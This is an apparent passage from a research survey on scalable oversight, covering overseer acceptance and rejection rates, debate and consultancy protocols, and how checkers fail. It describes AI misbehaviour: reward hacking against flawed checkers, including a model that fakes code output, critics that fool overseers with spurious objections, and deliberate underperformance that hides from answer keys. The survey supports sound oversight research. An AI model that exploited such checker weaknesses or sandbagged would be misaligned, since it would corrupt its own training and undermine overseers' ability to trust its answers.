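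This habit can make an overseer worse than a coin toss, as happened on some of the hard reasoning questions. Suppose a question has three options and the overseer always settles on a wrong one. It will accept 0% of right answers. It will reject a wrong answer only when the other model made a different mistake, which is 50% of the time if both mistakes are equally common. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, 25%. With ten options, the same overseer would reject eight out of nine wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy would be 44%. So the number of options affects how hard a test is to check, whatever the subject.

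The rejection rate depended on which model had written the answers. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves or made arithmetic errors, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Using a better overseer had limited benefit. When strong models wrote the maths answers, filtering out those the overseer rejected raised accuracy by at most about ten percentage points, whether the overseer was GPT-4o or a model with 7 billion parameters.

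Most of these models gave a verdict after fairly brief reasoning. Two models that reasoned at length did get better at rejecting wrong answers as the questions got easier, so the lack of a link between difficulty and rejection may not extend to newer overseers. The effect of a strong author did hold for these two models.

Making the questions harder therefore tests something different from having a stronger model write the answers. Suppose an overseer did well on earlier families only because it spotted contradictions and bad arithmetic. If the same model writes the answers, the overseer should do about as well on chemistry as it did on physics. But it should do much worse on the *same* physics questions if the answers come from a model that no longer makes such slips. So the physics questions with the new model's answers are a distinct family for testing whether the overseer only catches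 slips, but the chemistry questions with the old model's answers are not.

### Checking proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested overseers on longer and harder answers. They collected 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems are very hard for students but well short of research mathematics. Three leading models of 2025 wrote the solutions, and human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in them. The experts counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked proper justification.

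The weaker overseers accepted almost everything. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56% on single steps, and the published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and about 86% of wrong ones. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was the highest, at 87%. In one case, the overseer accepted a solution that made a general claim but proved it for only one value.

When overseers failed on Zhou and colleagues' hard questions, they typically rejected right answers. A plausible explanation for the difference from proofs is that a confused overseer can still compare a short final answer with its own, but an overseer that can't construct a proof has nothing to compare one with, so it accepts whatever it reads. If so, moving from short answers to proofs can change an overseer's typical error from rejecting right answers to accepting wrong ones, even within mathematics.

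Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking was easier than solving. They had each of the three models judge its own solutions, and found that on most problems it judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had got right. They take this as a hopeful sign that overseers may not need to be as capable as the systems they oversee.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. An overseer that accepts every step without checking is right about only the correct steps, so its checking score always equals the solver's score. If it rejects just a few obvious mistakes, it scores higher than the solver. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72, so there were plenty of mistakes to find. The result shows only that the models did better than they would have by accepting every step.

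### Equal accuracy, different tests

Suppose an overseer judges answers from two task families, and half of the answers in each are right. In family A, the overseer accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 45% of wrong ones. In family B, both rates are 70%. Accuracy is 70% in both families, so a paper that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
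| Acceptance rate | 95% | 70% |
| Rejection rate | 45% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 90% are right | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 20% are right | 55% | 70% |
| Right answers among those accepted, if 50% are right | 63% | 70% |
| Right answers among those accepted, if 20% are right | 30% | 37% |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison of two checkers on the same set of maths questions. A program that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

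The last two rows of the table matter if a developer lets the system try again until the overseer accepts something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this procedure. If the system answers correctly with probability p, the overseer's acceptance rate is a, and f is the share of wrong answers the overseer accepts, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = a × p / [a × p + f × (1 − p)]

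With fixed rates, further attempts can't raise the share above this level. They only make it more likely that the overseer accepts something.

Training against the overseer raises a more serious problem. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many answers, and training makes the ones that earned a reward more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled what happens when the rewards contain random errors. In their model, the outcome depends on

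J = a − f

If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and the errors only slow this down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. J is 0.40 in both family A and family B, so on this theory training should succeed in both. Gupta and Joshi found a modest difference between the two kinds of error in experiments on Python programming with random errors. At a J of 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

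But overseers rarely make random errors. They usually accept a wrong answer because of some feature it has, and training can teach the system to produce more answers with that feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this by planting systematic errors in an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Rejecting correct answers mostly just delayed learning. For example, when the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

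Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. A model trained with the perfect checker got 86% of problems right. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%. The model could start with "Certainly" and still solve the problem correctly, but "python" led it to write something that looked like code and make up the output.

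Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the overseer makes 60 errors in each of our two families. In family A, 55 of them are wrongful acceptances. In family B, 30 are wrongful acceptances and 30 are wrongful rejections. Training can often remove wrongful rejections on its own, because it favours whichever form of a right answer the overseer accepts. But it does not steer the system away from wrong answers that already earn the reward. A protocol could therefore improve a system in family B and damage it in family A, even though the overseer was equally accurate in both at the start.

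The two rates aren't enough to predict how training will go. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it ended worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of wrongful acceptance fixed, varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, and found that sharing can either suppress or amplify exploitation. Training on Family B could also go badly if a single easily learned feature accounted for all 30 of its wrongful acceptances.

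Other evidence suggests that a lenient checker need not be disastrous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that were naturally too lenient, with no planted errors, and found that training didn't amplify their acceptance of wrong programs. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs. The most important factor seems to be whether the system can find, and keep producing, wrong answers that the overseer accepts.

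The training signal alone generally isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that detecting accepted errors requires further information about correctness, for example from audits. Held-out families with known answers provide that information. If the rejection rate in family A fell from 45% to 10% during training while the acceptance rate stayed at 95%, J would drop from 0.40 to 0.05, and the overseer could teach the model almost nothing. A drop of that size is realistic, given that Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rate fell by 51 points when a stronger model wrote the answers.

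### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

A common way to choose a held-out family is to train on easy questions and test on hard ones, as in some of the pairs in GENIES.

In an early study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) were optimistic about how much of what models learn from easy questions carries over to hard ones. They used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and maths, maths word problems, and trivia that requires combining several facts. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six came from people or from the text: grade level, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly language models predicted the answer after training on varying amounts of data.

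Their main model was Llama-2-70B. They showed it eight or ten solved examples, or trained it lightly on 160, and tested it on hard questions only. Their score resembles PGR, but its starting point is the same model without any examples or training, instead of a weak teacher:

supervision gap recovered = (score after easy data − untrained score) / (score after hard data − untrained score)

Easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, but the share fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is.

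Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They took their measure of difficulty from *item response theory*, which testing organisations use to calibrate exams. It gives every question a difficulty β and every test-taker an ability θ, chosen to fit the observed results:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

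The test-takers were between 4,354 and 5,870 language models for each of six datasets. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the test groups got easier or harder relative to the training group, and models sometimes did worse than before training.

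Kordi and colleagues think the earlier studies overestimated generalization because they relied on human ideas of difficulty and used only two or three levels. That may partly explain the different results, but the studies also differ in other ways. Hase and colleagues used few examples and light training. Kordi and colleagues retrained whole models for five passes over a tenth of a dataset, which in the smallest case was about 76 questions, and such narrow training could do harm by itself. Kordi and colleagues also compared training with no training, while Hase and colleagues compared easy data with hard data. If hard data improves little on no training, easy data can provide most of that improvement and still be nearly useless.

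Because the studies disagree, success on slightly harder questions is weak evidence of success on much harder ones. Even the study with the more optimistic results found a decline at its widest gap in difficulty.

Both studies used correct labels to train models to answer questions rather than judge answers, so neither tested an overseer. Their results bear on whether a model can apply a skill learned on easy questions to hard ones, but an easy-to-hard split is a new test of *checking* only if the overseer's errors change. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that harder questions will often lower the acceptance rate and may not change the rejection rate.

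### Hard for whom?

People and language models disagree about which questions are hard. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with human measures using rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The strongest agreement was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition maths questions. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on school maths but at −0.08 on the competition questions. On college-level exam questions, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). Hase and colleagues had already found that their own measures of difficulty agreed poorly with one another.

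Questions that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. A question about an obscure enzyme is hard for most people because few have studied biochemistry, but a model may have read about the enzyme many times. A child can easily count the objects in a list, but language models have often gotten this wrong. A split by grade level would put the counting question in the easy training set, while a split by model performance might hold it out as hard. The two held-out families would contain different questions, so a method could pass on one and fail on the other.

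The right measure of difficulty depends on whether people or a model will check the answers. If people will, a family that is hard only for models may be easy for them to check. If a model will, school grades are a poor guide. Even a score based on thousands of models measures difficulty for models in general, which may differ from difficulty for the overseer. The form of item response theory used here also gives each question a single number, so a long calculation and an obscure fact count as equally hard if the same models fail on both.

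Difficulty scores are still an easy way to pick out candidate families. But to establish that a candidate differs in how hard it is to check, researchers need to measure the overseer's acceptance and rejection rates on it.

### Length, parts, cost and delay

Longer answers change how often an overseer accepts correct solutions and rejects flawed ones, even if its skill stays the same. Suppose an overseer accepts each correct step with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and rejects a solution if any step looks wrong. It will accept 60% of correct ten-step solutions but only 21% of correct thirty-step ones. It will also reject more of the flawed solutions as length increases, partly because it objects to correct steps. A higher rejection rate on long answers may therefore not mean that the overseer is better at finding the actual mistake.

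Some answers break into parts that an overseer can check one at a time. Pandit and colleagues compared asking for the first mistake directly with asking for a verdict on every step. Asking for a verdict on every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy at finding the first mistake from 52% to 66%, and GPT-5's from 71% to 77%, but several weaker models got worse at balancing the two kinds of error. Letting an overseer reason for longer also helped, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments did not. Checking by parts can miss omissions. In one proof by cases, the overseer approved the case that was present and didn't notice that another was missing.

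How often people run a test depends on the resources it requires. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a good checker must track the truth, take far less effort than producing an answer, and stay reliable when a system trains against it, and that only formal areas such as proof checking, program execution and game rules now meet all three conditions. Even these areas may fall short. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated search that, for 28.5% of sampled software tasks, found a patch that passed the tests but was already known to be wrong. They also point out that a proof checker can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Where a reliable test requires a laboratory experiment, most answers will get an easier check with different errors.

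Finally, some answers can't be checked until much later. A faulty program can fail within seconds, but a forecast or a treatment plan may take years to prove wrong, and until then the overseer has to go by how plausible it looks. Researchers can imitate this delay by using old forecasts and hiding the outcomes. The imitation only works if neither the overseer nor the AI system learned the outcomes during training.

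Researchers could record these properties for every family, including the ones they used for development:

| Property | What to record |
|---|---|
| Acceptance and rejection | Both rates, with the overseer, the model that wrote the answers, and the number of right and wrong answers |
| Effect of training | Both rates on the trained system's own answers, at the start and the end |
| Difficulty of solving | How often the overseer and the system each solve the tasks alone, and the source of any difficulty labels |
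| Length | Typical number of words and steps, and the time the overseer had |
| Parts | Both rates for single steps and for whole answers, and the share of mistakes that no single step reveals |
| Cost | Money or hours per verdict, and the share of answers that got the full test |
| Delay | Time until the truth is known, and what the overseer relied on before then |

Gupta and Joshi make nearly the same recommendation for the first two rows. The rejection rate is usually the hardest figure to measure precisely, because capable systems make few mistakes. With 100 wrong answers, a measured rejection rate of 45% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it can be distinguished from 70% but not from 50%. If a system gets 95% of 1,000 questions right, there are only 50 wrong answers to judge, and the margin grows to about 14 points.

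## What the overseer lacks: information, expertise or reasoning ability

An overseer can miss a wrong answer because it hasn't seen the evidence, doesn't know the subject, or can't follow the reasoning. The *oversight gap* is whatever the overseer lacks relative to the system it is judging. Two task families can be equally hard to check but have different gaps, and a protocol that closes one gap may not close another.

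Experimenters create an *information gap* by hiding something from the overseer, usually a text that the debaters can read. They create an *expertise gap* by choosing questions outside the overseer's field, as Recchia and colleagues did with law, medicine and Lojban. They typically create a *reasoning gap* by having a weaker model judge a stronger one on problems that state all the relevant facts, such as logic puzzles.

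In practice these gaps overlap. A weaker model usually both knows less and reasons less well. In Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY experiment, the five-minute limit had much the same effect as hiding the story.

Theoretical work sometimes reduces the gap to a single number. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that each participant has a capability κ, and that accuracy without help rises with it:

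accuracy alone = f(κ)

The overseer counts as weaker if its κ is lower than that of the systems advising it. This definition is convenient for proofs, but it doesn't account for what the overseer lacks. Someone who hasn't read a story and someone who can't follow a proof might both score 60% alone, and so have the same κ. A short quotation could be all the first person needs but would probably not help the second.

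### Nine tasks and six protocols

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps on tasks other than answering questions about a story hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks of 128 questions each and reduced every question to one right and one wrong option.

| What the overseer could see | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Question only, while the debaters also had a text | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation |
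| Everything the debaters saw | MMLU (exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems), GSM8K (school maths), GPQA (very hard science questions) |
| Everything the debaters saw, including images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) |

In two of the six protocols, the overseer had no debater or consultant and answered either alone or, on the hidden-text tasks, after reading the text. The others were consultancy, open consultancy, debate and *open debate*, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and its opponent takes the other side. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as every debater and consultant in the main experiments. The overseers were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all now obsolete.

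Debate beat consultancy on every task. This was a low bar, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the overseer's unaided accuracy is more informative:

| Overseer | Debate against no help, hidden text | Debate against no help, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
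| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the protocol had no effect. A value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it is the best of several comparisons. On the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as overseer, debate had no clear effect either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most relevant overseers, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

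Even on the hidden-text tasks, every overseer did best when it could read the text. Debate supplied some of the missing information, but it may not have done so mainly through argument. Kenton and colleagues point out that in an earlier QuALITY experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, overseers did better with the debaters' verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If debate works by showing the overseer the right passage, there is little reason to expect it to help an overseer that already has the whole text.

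Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest overseer chose the wrong answer. On the logic problems, the overseer's own logical errors caused 11 of 12 failures, even though the honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case. The overseer lacked the reasoning ability to use these objections. On TruthfulQA, half of the 12 failures came from ambiguous questions, and only one required outside information that the overseer lacked. More information would have fixed very few of the 24 mistakes.

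In the open protocols, the AI system chose which side to argue. It chose the right side more often on the hidden-text questions (88%) than on the image questions (71%). Overseers found an open consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the AI system had an opponent, overseers were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

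### The same science with and without a source

The nine tasks differ in many ways besides the gap, so it is hard to know why debate helped on some and not others. GPQA allows a closer comparison because it appears in two versions. Both use very difficult two-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. One version adds a source, an expert's explanation of the right answer, which the debaters can read and quote. A program marks whether each quotation is genuine.

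The unaided overseer sees exactly the same thing in both versions, a question and two options. Adding the source therefore takes nothing away from the overseer. It widens the gap by giving the debaters more, which changes several things at once:

- The honest debater knows why its answer is right. Without the source, it may be guessing.
- The dishonest debater has to argue against an explanation it has just read.
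- The overseer can rely on verified quotations, which it can't do in the other version.

The comparison holds the subject constant but doesn't isolate the information gap. If debate helps only when the debaters have the source, the reason may be that they didn't know enough science without it. An intermediate version, in which the debaters see the expert's explanation but can't prove that a quotation is genuine, could separate these possible causes. Any improvement over the version without a source would come from better-informed debaters, and any further improvement in the full version would come from verified quotations.

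The published significance tests pool tasks by type, so it is uncertain how much GPQA itself contributes to the pattern. Each version had only 128 questions, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and a modest difference between the two versions could easily be noise.

Suppose a team has shown that debate works on QuALITY, and the rival explanation is that it works only by delivering verified quotations. If that explanation is right, debate should also work on BoolQ, despite the new subject, and on GPQA with a source. GPQA without a source is distinct because debate should then provide no benefit. Removing the source from a set of science questions can therefore be a better test than moving from stories to Wikipedia. A pass would be easier to interpret than a fail, since a fail might mean only that the debaters lacked the necessary knowledge.

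### When nothing is hidden

More recent experiments have found benefits from debate on problems where the overseer sees everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids. One model wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The experimenters did not assign sides. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic.

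They scored the verdicts with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers and so doesn't reward an overseer for always agreeing. The gain in the table is in points out of 100.

| Debater and overseer | Task | Debater solves alone (%) | Overseer solves alone (%) | Difference | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | 8.5 | 14.0 |
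| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 15.7 |

The top two rows suggest that accuracy alone may not be enough to measure the gap. The difference in solving ability is almost identical in both, yet debate clearly helped the Qwen pair but not the gpt-oss pair. Part of the Qwen gain depended on the wording of the instructions, but it was still 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, while gpt-oss still showed no benefit.

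Elasky and colleagues found two other differences between the pairs where debate helped and the two where it didn't. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the overseer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the overseer checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage, and the overseer checked less when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

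With only five pairs, this is a hypothesis rather than an established rule, as the researchers say. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. But the hypothesis fits the logic failures from 2024, where a good objection was available and the overseer didn't use it.

These results don't flatly contradict the earlier ones. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a single advocate, whereas the disappointing 2024 result came from comparing debate with no help at all. The newer critic could also agree with a correct answer instead of inventing a case against it. The evidence now suggests that debate can narrow a reasoning gap, but only with a suitable critic and an overseer able to use it.

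In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also works when the overseer's verdicts train the system. *Reward hacking* is when a system learns to exploit mistakes in how it is scored. The team trained a model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as overseer and nothing hidden from it. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and its reward as a critic was higher when its reward as a solver was lower.

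Without a critic, the overseer's verdicts became less reliable as training continued, and the model's accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the same overseer alone and training on true answers. (This differs from the PGR of weak-to-strong studies, which starts from the weak teacher's own score.) The sustained accuracy matters more than the small two-point gain at the peak, because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

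A still weaker overseer was exploited sooner, although another round of debate made up for this. The result also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the overseer favoured longer ones. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues on easier maths problems found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the overseer with spurious objections.

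This experiment also shows that an oversight gap can appear during training. The model began slightly below the overseer's accuracy of about 67%, then quickly overtook it. A team that measured the gap only at the start would have found none. The test problems were a random half of the same collection, so the result provides little evidence about whether the trained model or its critic would cope with a different task family.

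### People outside their field

Experiments with people mostly create expertise gaps. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Showing people an argument for each option beforehand made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall.

In their second experiment, people could look up what they didn't know. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

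People given a list of suggested research questions scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without AI help also scored 73%. Searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they treated support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help, which may explain why the list didn't raise scores, but not why extensive searching helped so little.

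Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and "mirror life", which would use mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. They divided each topic into ten specific questions. For each question, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. About half the people in each experiment began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

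| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched, among those who began wrong | 35% | 41% |
| Switched, among those who began right | 11% | 44% |

The debate group started with lower accuracy, so its 16-point gain makes debate look more effective than the final accuracies do. The last two rows, calculated from the published counts, account for this difference in starting accuracy. The consultant argued for each side equally often and moved people almost equally towards and away from the truth, while debate moved them mainly towards it.

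In two of the remaining experiments, people read a debate, chose again, and then discussed the question with other people or with two AI models. The debate step raised accuracy from 52% to 63% in one and from 50% to 54% in the other. When these groups are combined with the main debate group, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, so about ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than 16. In the fifth experiment, people answered a *different* question on the same topic after the debate. They scored 58%, which was not clearly better than chance.

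The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Recchia and colleagues tested whether a protocol beats accepting an AI system's own best answer, while Carro and colleagues tested whether it improves on what people believed before. Five of the AI models that Carro and colleagues used as overseers answered about 85% or more of these questions correctly without help, so a person who just asked one of them would probably have done far better than 59%. So debate can help someone who lacks expertise and still not make that person a useful check on a system that is usually right.

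### Missing facts and missing methods

Expertise includes knowing facts and knowing how to judge evidence. A biologist knows what a particular enzyme does, and also knows whether an experiment's control group rules out another cause. A quotation from a reliable source can supply a missing fact, but someone who doesn't know how to judge evidence may have every relevant fact and still not see what follows, or may not realise that anything needs checking.

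*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats the person as the one who checks an AI system's claims, and it makes a related distinction between two kinds of error. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Expertise should reduce both, because an expert chooses better checks and makes fewer mistakes in applying them. More facts alone won't necessarily reduce either.

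Swapping one field for another may therefore leave the gap almost unchanged. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment provides some direct evidence for this. Their statistical model allowed the probability people gave to the right answer to vary by field and by question. They found essentially no variation between the four fields, but a lot between questions. If people would give the right answer a probability of 75% on an average question, they would give it only about 56% on a question one standard deviation harder.

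Four fields are too few to measure such variation well. The experimenters also chose questions so that GPT-4 was right on exactly three quarters in each field, which removed one way the fields might have differed. Still, surgery and contract law seem to have been much the same test for these overseers, so a team that developed a protocol on one would have learned little from holding out the other.

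A held-out task family is distinct if it changes what the overseer has to do, whether or not it also changes the field. Suppose a protocol did well on biology, and one possible explanation is that the debaters supplied missing facts. If that explanation is right, the protocol should do equally well on a legal question about which deadline a statute sets. It should do much less well on whether a delay was reasonable in the circumstances, because the overseer could know all the circumstances and still weigh them badly. The same change can be made within biology, by moving from what an enzyme does to whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

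One way to find out what overseers lack is to give it to them and see whether they improve. A researcher could have comparable groups answer the questions alone, with the relevant facts, and with the facts plus a worked example of how to judge a similar case. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Accuracy (%) | Alone | With facts | With facts and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about enzymes | 55 | 88 | 90 |
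| Facts about statutes | 55 | 86 | 89 |
| Whether an experiment supports its conclusion | 55 | 60 | 88 |

All three families start with the same accuracy gap. Enzymes and statutes turn out to have the same kind of gap, while the two biology families have different kinds. The facts must not reveal the answer, so the expert explanations in GPQA would be unsuitable.

Everyone in the no-AI group could search the same internet, yet the best two scored 90% and 88% and the worst two 50% and 58%. Access to facts can't explain that spread. Research skill might, but so might effort or luck, and there were only ten people.

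The 2022 sandwiching experiment offers another hint that what people lack affects how they use a protocol. On MMLU, where they lacked expertise, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. This fits the suspicion that people were often deferring to the model. On QuALITY, where they hadn't had time to read the story, Recchia and colleagues found an average of 4.5 whether the answer was right or wrong. The protocol raised accuracy on both tasks, but only the MMLU result supports the deference explanation.

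### Can a weak model stand in for a person?

Most of this evidence comes from models acting as overseers, mainly because of cost. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 by models. Training a system with debate takes far more judgments than people could provide.

However, the same debates affected people and models very differently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Three other commercial models barely changed or showed no significant gain. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they hardly had the expertise gap that the experimenters had created for people.

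Carro and colleagues tried to simulate people with a mistaken general belief by instructing models to hold it. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after, while people who really held the belief went from 20% to 44%. Someone using Claude as a stand-in would have concluded that debate entrenches errors in the group it helped most. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

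People in these experiments had little knowledge of the topic but ordinary adult judgment, and it is hard to find a model with both traits. Large models have too much knowledge, and models small enough to lack it may also be poor at following an argument, as Gemma's result suggests. Kenton and colleagues also raise the possibility that models have had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates.

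Weak models make better stand-ins for people when the experimenter creates the gap by hiding a text, because a model has no information about a story it was never trained on or shown. Khan and colleagues found that debates about hidden stories helped both people and models. Some patterns also carry over between models and people without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues' models and Recchia and colleagues' participants both got better at rejecting an AI system's wrong answer when they also saw the case for the other side. Information gaps are therefore the easiest to study with models in place of people, but they may be the least like the gap between people and a system that reasons better than they do.

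Before relying on a model to stand in for people on a new task family, researchers could give both a sample of the same debates and compare how often each switches from a wrong answer to a right one, and from right to wrong. Comparing overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, because people and the model could be equally accurate while reacting to the arguments in opposite ways. This comparison is unnecessary when a weaker model will be the actual overseer, as when a developer uses last year's model to train the next one. The experiment then tests the real arrangement, though its results may not apply to people.

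## What kinds of deception the task permits

A debater that has read a story the overseer hasn't seen can invent passages from it, or quote only real passages and still lead the overseer to the wrong answer. The oversight gap is the same in both cases, but a protocol that exposes invented passages may not stop a debater from misleading the overseer with real ones. So a held-out family can be a new test because it permits a different kind of deception, even if the subject, the difficulty and the overseer's ignorance stay the same.

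Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, sort misleading outputs by how they mislead. *Fabrication* is stating something false. *Omission* is leaving out something true that the reader needed. *Pragmatic distortion* is saying only true things in a way that suggests a false conclusion, for instance by citing a real source out of context. The structure of a task largely determines which of these would help a dishonest system:

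| Feature of the task | What a dishonest system could do |
|---|---|
| Only the system can read the source | Misreport it or quote it selectively |
| The answer should include everything relevant, as in a summary or a risk report | Leave something out |
| The answer rests on a long argument | Hide an error or a gap in one step |
| The overseer doesn't know how well the system can do | Underperform on purpose |
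| The question is about the system's own goals or knowledge | Deny having them |

A school maths problem permits very little deception, because no source is hidden from the reader and a wrong answer requires a wrong step somewhere on the page. A report on the risks of a new drug permits much more, because it can omit the worst finding even if every sentence in it is true.

Unlike most deception, underperformance doesn't require the system to say anything false. An answer key can show that an answer is wrong, but not that the system could have given a better one. Researchers can establish that only by comparing the system's performance under different conditions. Underperformance could also distort oversight experiments. If the debater assigned the right answer argued badly on purpose, overseer accuracy would fall, and researchers would probably blame the debate method.

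Existing test sets cover these kinds of deception unevenly. Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks for deception in language models. All 50 test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion, none as its main purpose. The imbalance is understandable, because someone scoring an omission has to decide what the system should have said, and someone scoring a distortion has to judge what a reader would infer. A team that picks its held-out families from existing benchmarks will therefore mostly be testing fabrication again.

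### What a quotation checker removes

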